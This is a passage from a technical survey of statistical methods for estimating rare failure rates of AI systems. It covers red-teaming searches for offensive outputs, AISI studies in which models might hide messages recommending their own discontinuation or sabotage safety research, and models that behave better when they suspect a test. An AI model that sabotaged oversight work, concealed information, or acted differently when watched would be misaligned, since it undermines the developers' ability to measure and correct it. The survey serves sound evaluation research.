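| Importance sampling based on earlier planners' difficulties | 5% | 0.054 |
| Random sampling | 5% | 0.135 |

BAMS found about ten times as many near-accidents as random sampling or ordinary importance sampling. The variance of its estimate was about 15 times smaller than with random sampling and 6 times smaller than with ordinary importance sampling. About one in ten of its final tests were near-accidents, but the true rate was one in 100, so an unweighted count would have overestimated the rate by a factor of ten.

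The 15-fold figure probably overstates the advantage over simple counting. With 2,246 segments chosen at random and a failure rate of 1%, the standard formula gives a relative variance of 0.044, a third of the published figure for random sampling. Sinha and colleagues drew the segments for that comparison according to random scores, and the unequal weights may have added variance. Compared with simple counting, the improvement would be about 5-fold. The table also shows that randomly chosen tests found near-accidents nearly as well as carefully chosen ones, as long as they included some that needed few resources. Choosing tests carefully made more difference to the variance than to finding near-accidents.

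BAMS has some weaknesses when failures are rarer. It needs a continuous severity score, and its 20 initial tests would rarely include a failure. Its final proposal also has no defensive component. A segment with a predicted probability of 0.001 is about 30 million times less likely to be sampled than one with a predicted probability of 1, so a near-accident there would have a very large weight. The exponent of 2.5 makes this worse. Sinha and colleagues chose it because it minimised the variance on the driving data, but a tester with a new system could not check in advance whether it would do the same there.

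They also estimate that multilevel splitting would need at least 2,973 tests to match the precision BAMS reached with 2,296. The true difference is probably larger, since their calculation assumes that one rerun per copy is enough. Splitting is also difficult to use with driving segments from a fixed list, because they have no natural "slightly changed" version.

### Cheap and biased, or cheap and random

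A natural test of the coding agent is easy to run because its conditions are random. It still uses the real agent and tools, so the average over many tests is right. A test in a simplified file system is easy to run because part of the real system is missing, and this can bias the average. If the trigger causes a deletion in 10% of runs there instead of 50%, the tester would estimate the overall failure rate at 0.0002 instead of 0.001, no matter how many tests they ran.

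The tester can therefore include natural tests in the final estimate, as in a defensive mixture. Tests in the simplified file system can help choose the proposal, but they should not enter the estimate unless the tester corrects them with results from the real system. BAMS follows the same rule and uses its low-compute tests only during the search.

The surrogate in BAMS models a low-compute test result as the true value plus an error that can vary from one segment to the next. It initially assumes that these errors average zero, but it can learn that low-compute tests make the car look safer than it is in some kinds of traffic. The driving experiment didn't test this much, because its low-compute tests ran the same simulator fewer times, so most of their error was random. Sinha and colleagues mention two simulators that need less compute and would be more likely to have a systematic bias,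 one with traffic that doesn't react to the car and one with a simplified planner, but they did not try either.

### Choosing the design with the lowest failure rate

A developer who can change the system wants the version that fails least. Buckingham and colleagues study this problem for designs such as electronic components, where manufacturing adds a small random error $u$ to the intended design $x$. The product fails if its measured performance $f(x+u)$ reaches a threshold $c$. They look for the $x$ with the lowest failure probability, which may be between one in a million and one in a hundred million.

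No affordable number of tests could measure such a rate for even one design. Buckingham and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian process to $f$ and compute the failure probability from the surrogate:

$$P_n(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_n(x+u)-c}{\sigma_n(x+u)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the surrogate's mean and standard deviation after $n$ tests, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single test is useful for many designs, because manufacturing errors could turn any nearby design into the one tested.

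They propose two ways to choose the next test. The first, a version of Thompson sampling, draws a function at random and finds the design that would fail least under it. It then tests that design with a manufacturing error that is fairly likely to occur and may or may not cause a failure. The second, knowledge gradient, chooses the test expected to most improve the best achievable value of $-\log P_n(x)$.

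Both methods calculate $P_n(x)$ by importance sampling, drawing random errors three times as large as the real ones. If a product fails when one error exceeds 5 times its real standard deviation, the larger errors raise the share of failing draws from about one in 3.5 million to about one in 20. The draws use only the surrogate, so they take computing time but no tests.

This proposal becomes inefficient with many errors because it also enlarges those unrelated to the failure. In the same example, measuring the probability to about 10% takes roughly 8,000 draws with one error and 420,000 with six. With 16 errors, it takes about a billion, three times as many as ordinary sampling. Buckingham and colleagues used evenly spread draws, which reduce the uncertainty, and some of their products can fail in several directions. Their results for 16 dimensions are still probably less precise than those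 for two. The researchers suggest that proposals adapted to the failure region could improve the method.

The comparison covered 12 artificial problems with 2 to 16 dimensions, and each was repeated 30 times. The more accurate of two versions of knowledge gradient was best or joint best on 10 problems. Older methods spread their tests along the whole border between passing and failing, while the new ones concentrated on the parts of the border close to a good design. On a problem with a circular border, where every part matters equally, one of the older methods did just as well. Thompson sampling also did well on most problems, but it made no progress on one with 1,024 local minima. Thompson sampling takes a few seconds to choose a test, compared with up to about 40 seconds for knowledge gradient, so it may suit tests that are quick to run.

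These problems were easier than searching for rare failures in an AI system. Each test returned an exact performance value, and in the three randomly generated problems a third of the design space failed, so the early tests could quickly find the border between passing and failing designs. The failure rates were tiny only because the best designs were far from that border relative to the size of the manufacturing errors.

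Buckingham and colleagues judged the chosen designs by running the true function about a million times, which is easy for an artificial problem. A developer with a real system would have only the surrogate's prediction, extrapolated from at most a few hundred tests. The developer would need a separate estimate from tests of the system itself before relying on a predicted failure rate of one in ten million.

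### A certified upper bound

Someone deciding whether to release a system may prefer an upper bound on the failure rate to an estimate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive such a bound for targeted tests in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They first explore with a Gaussian process fitted to pass/fail results, mostly testing uncertain conditions near the predicted border between passing and failing, but occasionally testing random ones. They then enclose the predicted failures in a simple geometric shape and draw new tests from a defensive mixture of that shape and the deployment distribution.

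Let $Z_i = r(z_i)\,y_i$ be the weighted result of each new test, with mean $\bar Z$ and sample variance $\hat V$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the failure rate is at most

$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}, \qquad W = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

The second term allows for the variation among the results. The third allows for failures the tests may have missed entirely, and it shrinks only as the number of tests $N$ grows. The bound holds even if the exploration went badly, because the tester fixes the mixture before drawing the new tests. It also holds when repeated tests under the same conditions can give different results, as they do for language models.

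The price of this protection is easy to see for the coding agent with one trigger. The table uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and 95% confidence, and assumes that the results match their expected values. The last column gives the standard bound from counting failures in natural tests:

| Number of tests | Bound from the defensive mixture | Bound from natural tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0120 | 0.0047 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0017 |
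| 100,000 | 0.00113 | 0.00118 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00102 | 0.00105 |

About 890 tests were enough to estimate the failure rate of 0.001 to within about 10%, but the estimate is that precise only if there is no second trigger. A certified upper bound that close to the rate takes over 100,000 tests, because it has to hold even if there is a second trigger. Knowing the first trigger does not help rule out others, so with fewer than about 45,000 tests, the tester gets a tighter upper bound by counting natural failures.

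Dietrich and colleagues found a clearer advantage in their own experiments. They ran a million tests on a simulated four-rotor drone at a confidence of 99.9999%. Their bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from natural tests and a true failure rate of about 0.0137. In a cruise-control problem with a failure rate of about 0.8%, the gap between their bound and the true rate shrank almost in proportion to the number of tests, while the gap for natural tests shrank only with the square root of that number. Both systems fail roughly once in 100 tests, so natural tests produce many failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, it would take tens of millions of tests to reduce the third term alone to the size of the failure rate, even at 95% confidence.

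## Language models: setting prompts and environments

The methods in earlier sections rely on a measure of how close conditions are to each other and on knowing how often each occurs in real use. Someone testing a language model starts with neither, because the conditions are mostly text, which has no obvious measure of distance, and nobody knows in advance what people will type.

### What the tester can set, and at what cost

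An agent works from a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys it), a task, messages from a user and replies from tools. The tester can write all of these and decide whether the agent has access to the real internet.

| Condition | How the tester sets it | What still varies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Writes it | Nothing | Very little per test |
| Task | Writes it or picks it from real use | Nothing | Writing time |
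| Tool replies | Edits recorded replies, or has a second model write them | With a second model, the details of each reply | A clean run beforehand, or extra model calls |
| Simulated user | Gives instructions to a second model | Every message | Extra model calls at each turn |
| Network access | Blocks it, opens it or simulates it | With open access, whatever live sites return | Building a convincing simulation |

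Even when the tester fixes the prompt and environment, the model's wording stays random unless the tester makes it pick the most probable word every time.

Writing every tool reply by hand is slow, so testers often give the job to a second model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this with an open-source tool called Petri. The tester describes a scenario and an evaluator model plays the user and the tools, so the tester sets the scenario only loosely. In one case, the task was about improving a model's mathematics, but the evaluator turned it into one about teaching models to solve homework instead of tutoring, and the tested models sometimes refused it. Because the instructions to the evaluator may not match what happened, a surrogate model should take its inputs from the log of the run.

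Petri's evaluator can also roll a conversation back and try something else, which makes failures harder to count. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of branches and the evaluator runs three independent branches of every scenario, the behaviour occurs at least once in 27% of scenarios. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the last branch, for any branch and for the average over branches. Only the average resembles a failure rate under fixed conditions, and it also depends on what made the evaluator roll back.

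The costs also differ from those in the cost-varying problem of Tay and colleagues, where a control set costs the same in every test. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) wanted to vary 12 conditions in each simulated workplace. They found it hard to design workplaces in which all 12 made sense, and they consider this the main limit on how many different workplaces they could build. Once a workplace supports a condition, changing the condition's value usually means swapping some text, so most of the cost comes before the first test. In the running example, suppose the tester could build a fault generator once and then run scripted tests at 1 unit each. A blind sweep through the 500 tool errors takes 750.5 tests on average, compared with 1,000 natural tests, so building the generator would lower the average total cost of even a single search if it cost less than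 about 250 units.

### Giving text coordinates

A Gaussian process requires a measure of how close two tests are. For text, the usual solution is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used embeddings for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures. The prompts came from pools of up to a million, collected from dialogue datasets and language models. A classifier scored each reply from −1 to 1, and replies scoring above 0 counted as offensive.

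The search first runs a random sample of prompts and fits a Gaussian process to the scores. It then picks further prompts by expected improvement minus a penalty for sharing many word sequences with the failures already found. Suppose one prompt has a predicted score of 0.6 but would bring the overlap among failures to 0.5, while another has a predicted score of 0.4 and would bring it to 0.2. With a penalty weight of 1, the search prefers the second prompt, whose score after the penalty is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the first. The search also treats every past failure as if it had only just crossed the threshold, so finding a very offensive reply doesn't stop it from pursuing milder failures.

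A second version edits the prompts by replacing words. One surrogate predicts how high a score each original prompt could reach after editing, and another scores the edited prompts. On the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, this version found over three times as many failing prompts as the baseline methods within 20,000 queries.

These conditions were favourable because the classifier graded every reply, so the search could learn from near misses. Prompts with similar meanings also tend to draw similarly offensive replies. It is less clear that similar inputs lead agents to behave similarly. If a tester embedded the text of the 500 tool errors, two messages about a missing folder would be close together, but perhaps only one would lead the coding agent to delete files.

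*ProEval*, from Google DeepMind, offers coordinates that depend on failures instead of meaning. If several earlier models have answered the same questions, each question's coordinates are those models' scores on it, measured from their average. Here is an example with five earlier models, where 1 is a failure:

| Question | Scores of the five earlier models | Average | Prediction after the new model fails A |
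|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | (tested) |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions use the Gaussian process formula with a noise variance of 0.1. One failure on A makes a failure on B likely and a failure on C unlikely, whatever the questions are about. With coordinates of this kind or with trained embeddings, ProEval often estimated a model's average score to within 1% after testing 1 to 27 inputs. When it also had a language model write new tests based on known hard cases, it found failures at about 2 to 5 times the rate of other methods that generate tests this way.

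A search that uses score coordinates can't find a new kind of failure. No earlier model failed question D, for example, so its coordinates are all zero. The surrogate therefore predicts a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty, and no result on the other questions can change that prediction. The embedding version avoids this by computing D's coordinates from the question's text. To guard against misleading comparisons, ProEval also groups earlier models by their score patterns and makes no estimate if fewer than three resemble the new model.

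Some failures depend on a whole conversation. *Value Probes* (2026) describes a search in which an auditor model proposes several next turns and the search keeps the most promising branches. A learned value function predicts how each unfinished branch is likely to turn out, and a language-model judge scores only the finished transcripts, which avoids many extra calls to the judge. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) aims for coverage instead, placing prompts in a two-dimensional space of behaviour and mapping safety scores across it for three models, including GPT-5-Mini. A developer can use the map to see how far a failure extends, but the share of the map that fails isn't a failure rate, because real prompts aren't spread evenly over it.

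### Rare failures over a defined distribution of prompts

To measure a failure rate, the tester has to specify which prompts it averages over. Wu and Hilton defined the task as estimating the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property when its inputs come from a formally specified distribution. In their benchmark, each token (a word or part of one) in the prompt is drawn independently from a given distribution, and they estimate how often the model ranks one particular token as most likely to come next. Their three models have only one, two and four layers, so they could run about 4.3 billion random prompts for each of eight distributions to get reference rates.

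Two of the methods search for prompts that produce the target token and apply importance sampling. For the rarest tokens they often find no such prompt, so their estimate is zero. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation (the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a word) into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so a thousand prompts give a million combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is not quite true, and it tends to overestimate the rates of the rarest tokens.

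Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply multilevel splitting to the same activations, for rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Their severity score is the margin between the target token and its strongest competitor. They also propose a better way to compare estimators. Earlier comparisons used losses that are infinite or undefined for an estimate of zero. The new loss for an estimate $p$ of a true rate $q$ is

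$$q^{\alpha-2}\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt .$$

The factor in front makes a given relative error count about equally at every true rate. The small shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The integral is a proper scoring rule, which means that an estimator can't lower its expected loss by reporting anything other than its honest probability. For a true rate of $10^{-7}$ and the shifts used in the paper, the loss is as follows:

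| Estimate | Loss with $\alpha = 1.5$ | Loss with $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Zero | about 330 | about 300,000 |

The best method depended on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, splitting did best on two of the models and about as well as quadratic logit decomposition on the third. With $\alpha = 2$, the older method did best because its overestimates avoided the larger penalty. Someone deciding whether to release a model may well prefer that bias, but the more accurate estimate would be more useful for choosing which of many failures to investigate.

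Both methods need access to the model's internals, and splitting may reach activations that no real text produces. The reference rates are also uncertain. At a rate of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion prompts contain about four hits, so the reference rate has a relative standard error of 48%. A larger problem is that the benchmark differs from real use. A harmful action by an agent is rarely a single token, and real prompts are not strings of independent tokens. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested their estimator on models of modern size.

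### RARETRAP

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to large models through their ordinary interface. Splitting needs slightly changed versions of a test, which are hard to define for text. Their method, RARETRAP, gets them by generating each prompt from 200 random numbers with a standard normal distribution. If $\mathbf z$ is the list of numbers, the point for position $\ell$ in the prompt is

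$$\mathbf e_\ell = \boldsymbol\mu + \mathbf C^{1/2}\,\mathbf Q\,\mathbf R_\ell\,\mathbf z .$$

Here $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $\mathbf C$ are the mean and covariance of the token embeddings in an open model, often a small one, used only to build the prompts. $\mathbf Q$ places the 200 numbers in that model's larger embedding space, and $\mathbf R_\ell$ rotates them differently for each of 40 positions. The method then takes the nearest token to each point. A small change in $\mathbf z$ keeps some tokens and replaces others with close neighbours, which allows the small steps that splitting requires.

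RARETRAP first runs 200 prompts and stops if at least 20 fail. Otherwise it extends the first set to 1,000, keeps the most severe tenth, and runs 900 new prompts at each further level. The researchers studied two failures with natural severity scores: very long responses and repetitive responses. RARETRAP reached the failure within 3,700 tests in all 40 combinations of open-weight model, prompt-building model and failure.

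The table shows some results for responses of at least 20,000 tokens, with prompts built from the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The last column gives the most tests that plain sampling could need to match RARETRAP's precision. It comes from the previous section's best-case formula for splitting, because Eshra and colleagues compare the two methods only at equal numbers of tests.

| Model | Estimated rate | Tests used | Plain tests for the same precision, at most |
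|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 200 | 200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 1,900 | 4,000 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 0.013 | 1,900 | 4,800 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 2,800 | 13,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.00034 | 3,700 | 103,000 |

At a failure rate of 7%, splitting has no advantage. At 0.034%, it could be up to 28 times more efficient, and 3,700 plain tests would have a 29% chance of finding no failures. In the four cases where the researchers ran both methods, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. The researchers make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates.

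These rates describe artificial prompts. The construction does not ensure that the 40 tokens form a sentence, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with a safety filter. Changing the model that builds the prompts can also change the rate greatly. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the rate of overlong responses was 0.545 with prompts built from its own embeddings and 0.0093 with those from Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the rates as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

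The two failures also suit splitting unusually well, because a response of 2,000 tokens is a useful step towards one of 20,000. An agent may delete a user's files without any comparable warning.

OpenAI's deployment simulation uses far more realistic prompts. According to Eshra and colleagues, it measures undesired behaviour in contexts that resemble real conversations, but loses precision when the behaviour is rare. For now, testers have to choose between a realistic distribution, which limits how rare a failure they can measure, and an artificial one that allows splitting.

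Jones and colleagues forecast how risk grows beyond the number of queries they can test. They measure the elicitation probability of each query in a moderate sample, then extrapolate using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest elicitation probability is 0.00001 among 100 queries, 0.0001 among 1,000 and 0.001 among 10,000. If the pattern continued, a million queries would include one with a probability of about 0.1. The method can work even if the sample contains no failures, as long as the sample shows the start of the trend. The forecast will miss the worst failures if they come from an unusual kind of query that is absent from the sample. Parulekar and Liu suggest that more accurate estimates for single queries could improve such forecasts.

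### Which conditions change behaviour

A tester who can't afford to set everything needs to know which conditions matter. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces. In each, the model had an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the AI or failing to escalate a security incident. They varied these 12 conditions independently and at random:

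| Condition | What varied | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal | Among the four largest effects |
| Goal conflict | Whether the AI's goal conflicts with people's | Among the four largest effects |
| Instruction against misbehaviour | Five settings | Among the four largest effects |
| Independence instruction | Act alone or consult people | Among the four largest effects |
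| Threat to the AI | Replacement, restriction or neither | Direction less consistent |
| Privacy of reasoning | Whether anyone will read it | Direction less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether people will review the action | Weak and inconsistent |
| Efficacy | Whether the action would achieve its aim | Small |
| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | Mostly as instructed |
| Irrelevant content | Little or much | Depends on the developer |
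| Date | Eight dates | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning tag | Eight labels for the reasoning section | Very small |

The 12 conditions allow about 7.4 million combinations in each workplace, far too many to test separately. Järviniemi and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression, in which each value of a condition multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by a fixed factor. If the rate is 0.1% and three conditions each double the odds, the regression predicts a rate of about 0.8%. Every sample helps to estimate the effects of all 12 conditions.

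This efficiency depends on the effects combining so simply. Each pair of model and workplace received about 2,500 samples on average. If a failure needed one particular value of each of the three eight-valued conditions, only about five of those samples could have shown it. The study is therefore good at finding conditions that raise the failure rate broadly, but poor at finding failures that need a specific combination of conditions.

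Six of the 12 conditions are strategic, meaning they affect whether misbehaviour would serve the AI's goals. For each of 17 models with enough data, the researchers averaged how much the strategic conditions explained by themselves and how much more they explained when added to the other six. The result was slightly over half of what all 12 conditions explained, and between 30% and 70% for most models. The researchers found no clear trend in this share as models became more capable, though more capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflict.

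Testers who can control only some conditions should control the goal and the main instructions, and leave the date and the reasoning tag to chance. They should check the effect of irrelevant content separately for each developer's models, since more of it increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. A tester who reused the settings that worked best on one developer's model might miss failures in another's.

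The first versions of the study's workplaces typically produced no failures, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. Revising scenarios this way can make a condition seem to cause failures when it doesn't. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the AI is threatened with replacement, each with a true failure rate of 2%, and runs each 50 times. There is an 80% chance that the worst version shows a rate of 6% or more. If the tester removes the threat from that version and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 2%. The threat will seem to have caused most of the failures even though it had no effect.

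Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by trying each revision on randomly chosen conditions and models, instead of on the combination they expected to be worst. This protects comparisons between conditions, but it does not make the overall rates realistic, because they come from workplaces designed to produce failures.

### A search for sabotage

Souly and colleagues, also at the institute, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in an AI company. Each scenario combined four settings: the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the work threatened to change or replace the model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user.

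They found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models. A language-model grader flagged a small share of runs, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm, usually because the model had a reasonable explanation for a poor choice. The two newest Claude models often refused the work, especially when the research aimed to change traits such as self-preservation. A model that refuses a task has little opportunity for hidden sabotage, so frequent refusals reduce the number of informative tests.

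The four models date from 2025, and the result provides little evidence about their successors. It also covers a limited set of scenarios. Souly and colleagues caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, or only after a trigger the tests didn't include.

### When the model takes the situation for a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, and the tester can influence this suspicion but not set it. Souly and colleagues measured the suspicion by searching the models' output and reasoning for any mention of a possible test, and by asking models to tell test transcripts from real ones.

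| Model | Mentions a possible test, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the researchers couldn't see its full reasoning. Mentions are also an unreliable sign of what a model believes, because models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned as if the situation were real. A model could also suspect a test without writing it down.

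To find out what reveals that a session is a test, the researchers summarised the tasks from the institute's real coding sessions and ran them again in their simulated environment. When models compared the simulated sessions with the real ones, the best was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the environment was fairly convincing. The sabotage scenarios were still easy to tell from real use because their tasks were unusually sensitive, which better tool replies cannot hide. But if a model in deployment were as likely to classify such a task as a test, the test would still represent real use.

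The bias follows from a simple average. Let $r$ be the share of test runs in which the model takes the situation for a test, $f_{\text{test}}$ its failure rate in those runs and $f_{\text{real}}$ its failure rate in the others. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = r\,f_{\text{test}} + (1-r)\,f_{\text{real}} .$$

If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and $r$ is 0.36, the measured rate is 64% of the rate without suspicion. With $r = 0.99$, it is only 1%. The measured rate can also be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that artificial scenarios may lead a model to play a role. If $r$ is 0.3 and the model fails in 2% of suspected tests and 0.1% of other cases, the measured rate is 0.67%, nearly seven times the rate without suspicion. No published figure gives $f_{\text{test}}$ and $f_{\text{real}}$ for these models, so the size and direction of the bias are unknown.

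If a model behaves well when it recognises a test, this can distort the search for failures as well as the estimate of how often they occur. Suppose one task has a true failure rate of 10%, but the model recognises it as a test 95% of the time. A second task has a true failure rate of 1%, and the model recognises it 10% of the time. If the model never fails when it recognises a test, the measured failure rates are 0.5% and 0.9%, so the search concentrates on the second task, although the first is more dangerous.

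Importance sampling doesn't remove this bias, because its weights correct for how often a condition occurs but not for how the model behaves under it. If the scripted version of the dangerous tool error looks fake to the coding agent in 40% of runs and the agent is then careful, the weighted estimate falls from 0.001 to 0.0006. Running more tests doesn't remove the bias either, as with the simplified file system in the previous section.

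Changing one condition can also change whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that goal conflict, threats, oversight and efficacy all affected how often three Claude 4.5 models mentioned a test, changing the odds by at most a factor of about two. Part of a condition's measured effect on misbehaviour may therefore come from making the scenario look more or less like a test. Excluding runs in which the model mentions a test would not fully separate the two effects, because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

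UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* lists as a key next step methods that optimise for failures while keeping scenarios realistic. AISI's research agenda includes the related question of whether a model contains enough information to construct the situations in which it would misbehave.

A tester could use Bayesian optimisation to search for failures while keeping scenarios realistic. They could fit one surrogate to the failure rate and another to the rate at which the model recognises that it is being tested, then consider only scenarios whose predicted recognition rate is below a limit. The second surrogate would be much easier to fit, because measuring a recognition rate of 20% to within about 10% of its value takes 400 tests, whereas measuring a failure rate of 0.1% equally precisely takes 99,900. But if the search rewards scenarios in which the model doesn't mention a test,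 it may find ones in which the model suspects a test but doesn't say so. The tester would have to check the chosen scenarios by another method, such as mixing them with real sessions and asking the model to tell them apart.

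## Language models: sampling rare outputs at lower cost

When a tester fixes the prompt and every tool reply, the wording of the model's output still varies randomly, so the dangerous tool error in the running example leads to a deletion in only half of the runs. A rate of 0.5 is easy to measure by repeating the test. But suppose one of the other 499 errors also leads to a deletion, once in a million runs. Even if the tester scripts that error, they would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing the deletion.

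### Output randomness and access to the model

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $L$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$p(y) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1}).$$

Through an ordinary interface, a tester can send the same prompt repeatedly and count failures. More access allows cheaper methods:

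| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Complete outputs | Counting failures |
| Continuing a partial output | Copying promising beginnings, or rewriting endings |
| Token probabilities | Reweighting outputs drawn from a different model |
| Internal representations | Judging a partial output before its text reveals much |
| Model weights | Training a copy that fails more often |

Token probabilities are especially useful if the failure is a single token. The tester can read the token's probability at each step, even if the model doesn't produce it, and add up these probabilities until the token appears or the output ends. On average, this sum exactly equals the probability that the token appears. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure a rate of about $4\times10^{-9}$ to within 0.74% from roughly a million outputs.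 Counting failures would take about 4.6 trillion outputs to reach the same precision. Deleting a file usually takes several tokens, and an agent can do it in many ways, so harmful actions need more general methods.

### Weighted Ensemble

Weighted Ensemble, which Liu and colleagues adapted from molecular simulation, is a form of splitting that works on partial outputs. All the text comes from the original model, but the method spends more of it on beginnings that look likely to end in failure:

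1. Start $N$ empty outputs, each with weight $1/N$.
2. Let the model extend each of them by a fixed number of tokens.
3. Group partial outputs that seem to have a similar chance of failing.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group at random, in proportion to weight, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are complete, then add up the weights of those that failed.

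Suppose a tester is following 20 partial outputs. One looks dangerous and has a weight of 0.1, while the other 19 look harmless and share the remaining 0.9. The tester replaces the dangerous output with ten copies, each with weight 0.01, and the harmless outputs with ten draws from their group, each with weight 0.09, so both groups keep their total weight. If the dangerous beginning leads to failure 20% of the time, it adds 0.02 to the estimate on average, with or without copying. Continuing it once would add either 0 or 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Continuing ten copies reduces the standard deviation to 0.013.

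The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but poor groups make it less precise. If just one of the apparently harmless outputs fails, it adds 0.09 to the estimate. Liu and colleagues therefore group the beginnings of outputs by the model's internal representations, because the first few words are a poor guide to how an output will end. Once the text is longer, they group by a classifier's score for the text so far.

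They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and estimated how often it produces a toxic story from a given opening. The rarest case in their main comparison had a rate of about 0.0000124, according to roughly a million plain samples. Each estimate used 14,336 outputs. The last column compares the variance with that of plain sampling:

| How the method grouped partial outputs | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate | Gain over plain sampling |
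|---|---|---|---|
| Internal representations, then classifier score | 0.0000129 | 0.0000200 | 2.16 times |
| Classifier score throughout | 0.0000186 | 0.0000479 | 0.38 times |
| At random | 0.0000214 | 0.0000700 | 0.18 times |

The best version was about as precise as plain sampling with twice as many outputs. Its average estimate was 4% from the reference value, but a single estimate can be much further off, because the standard deviation is 1.6 times the true rate. The reference value is also uncertain, because it is based on about 13 toxic stories. A clearer benefit is that only about 3% of the estimates were zero, whereas plain sampling with 14,336 outputs would find no toxic story 84% of the time.

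Liu and colleagues also measured how often larger models comply with harmful requests. For one category of request to Llama-3.1-8B, the reference rate was 0.0025, and five estimates, each from 1,024 outputs, averaged 0.0031. For a category with a rate of 0.026, their estimates varied about as much as plain counts of 1,024 outputs would, since plain counting leaves little room for improvement when failures are that common.

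Weighted Ensemble has another advantage if the developer later changes the definition of failure. The researchers first estimated how often stories crossed a strict toxicity threshold, then reused the same outputs to estimate how often stories crossed a looser one, which about seven times as many did. The versions of Weighted Ensemble that used internal representations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference on average. Two methods that sample from a proposal distribution aimed at the original failure gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely produced stories that crossed only the looser threshold.

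### Iterative unalignment

Yang and colleagues use a changed copy of the model as the proposal for importance sampling. They train the copy to fail more often, draw outputs from it, and multiply each failing output by the weight

$$r(y) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{p(y_\ell \mid y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1})}{q(y_\ell \mid y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1})},$$

where $q$ gives the copy's token probabilities. Training needs a signal that tends to rise as failure becomes more likely, even while no output fails. For an agent that deletes files, this might be the probability of issuing any delete command. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's, and the method strengthens it when the weights become too uneven. After training, the researchers freeze the copy and estimate the rate from new outputs.

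The copy has to fail often, and in the same ways as the original. With $N$ outputs, the relative variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r_q}{r_q} + \frac{\chi^2}{r_q}\right].$$

Here $r_q$ is the share of the copy's outputs that fail, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the copy's mix of failures differs from the original's. If half of the copy's outputs fail and its mix of failures matches the original's exactly, 100 outputs are enough to estimate the original's failure rate with a relative error of about 10%, however rare its failures are.

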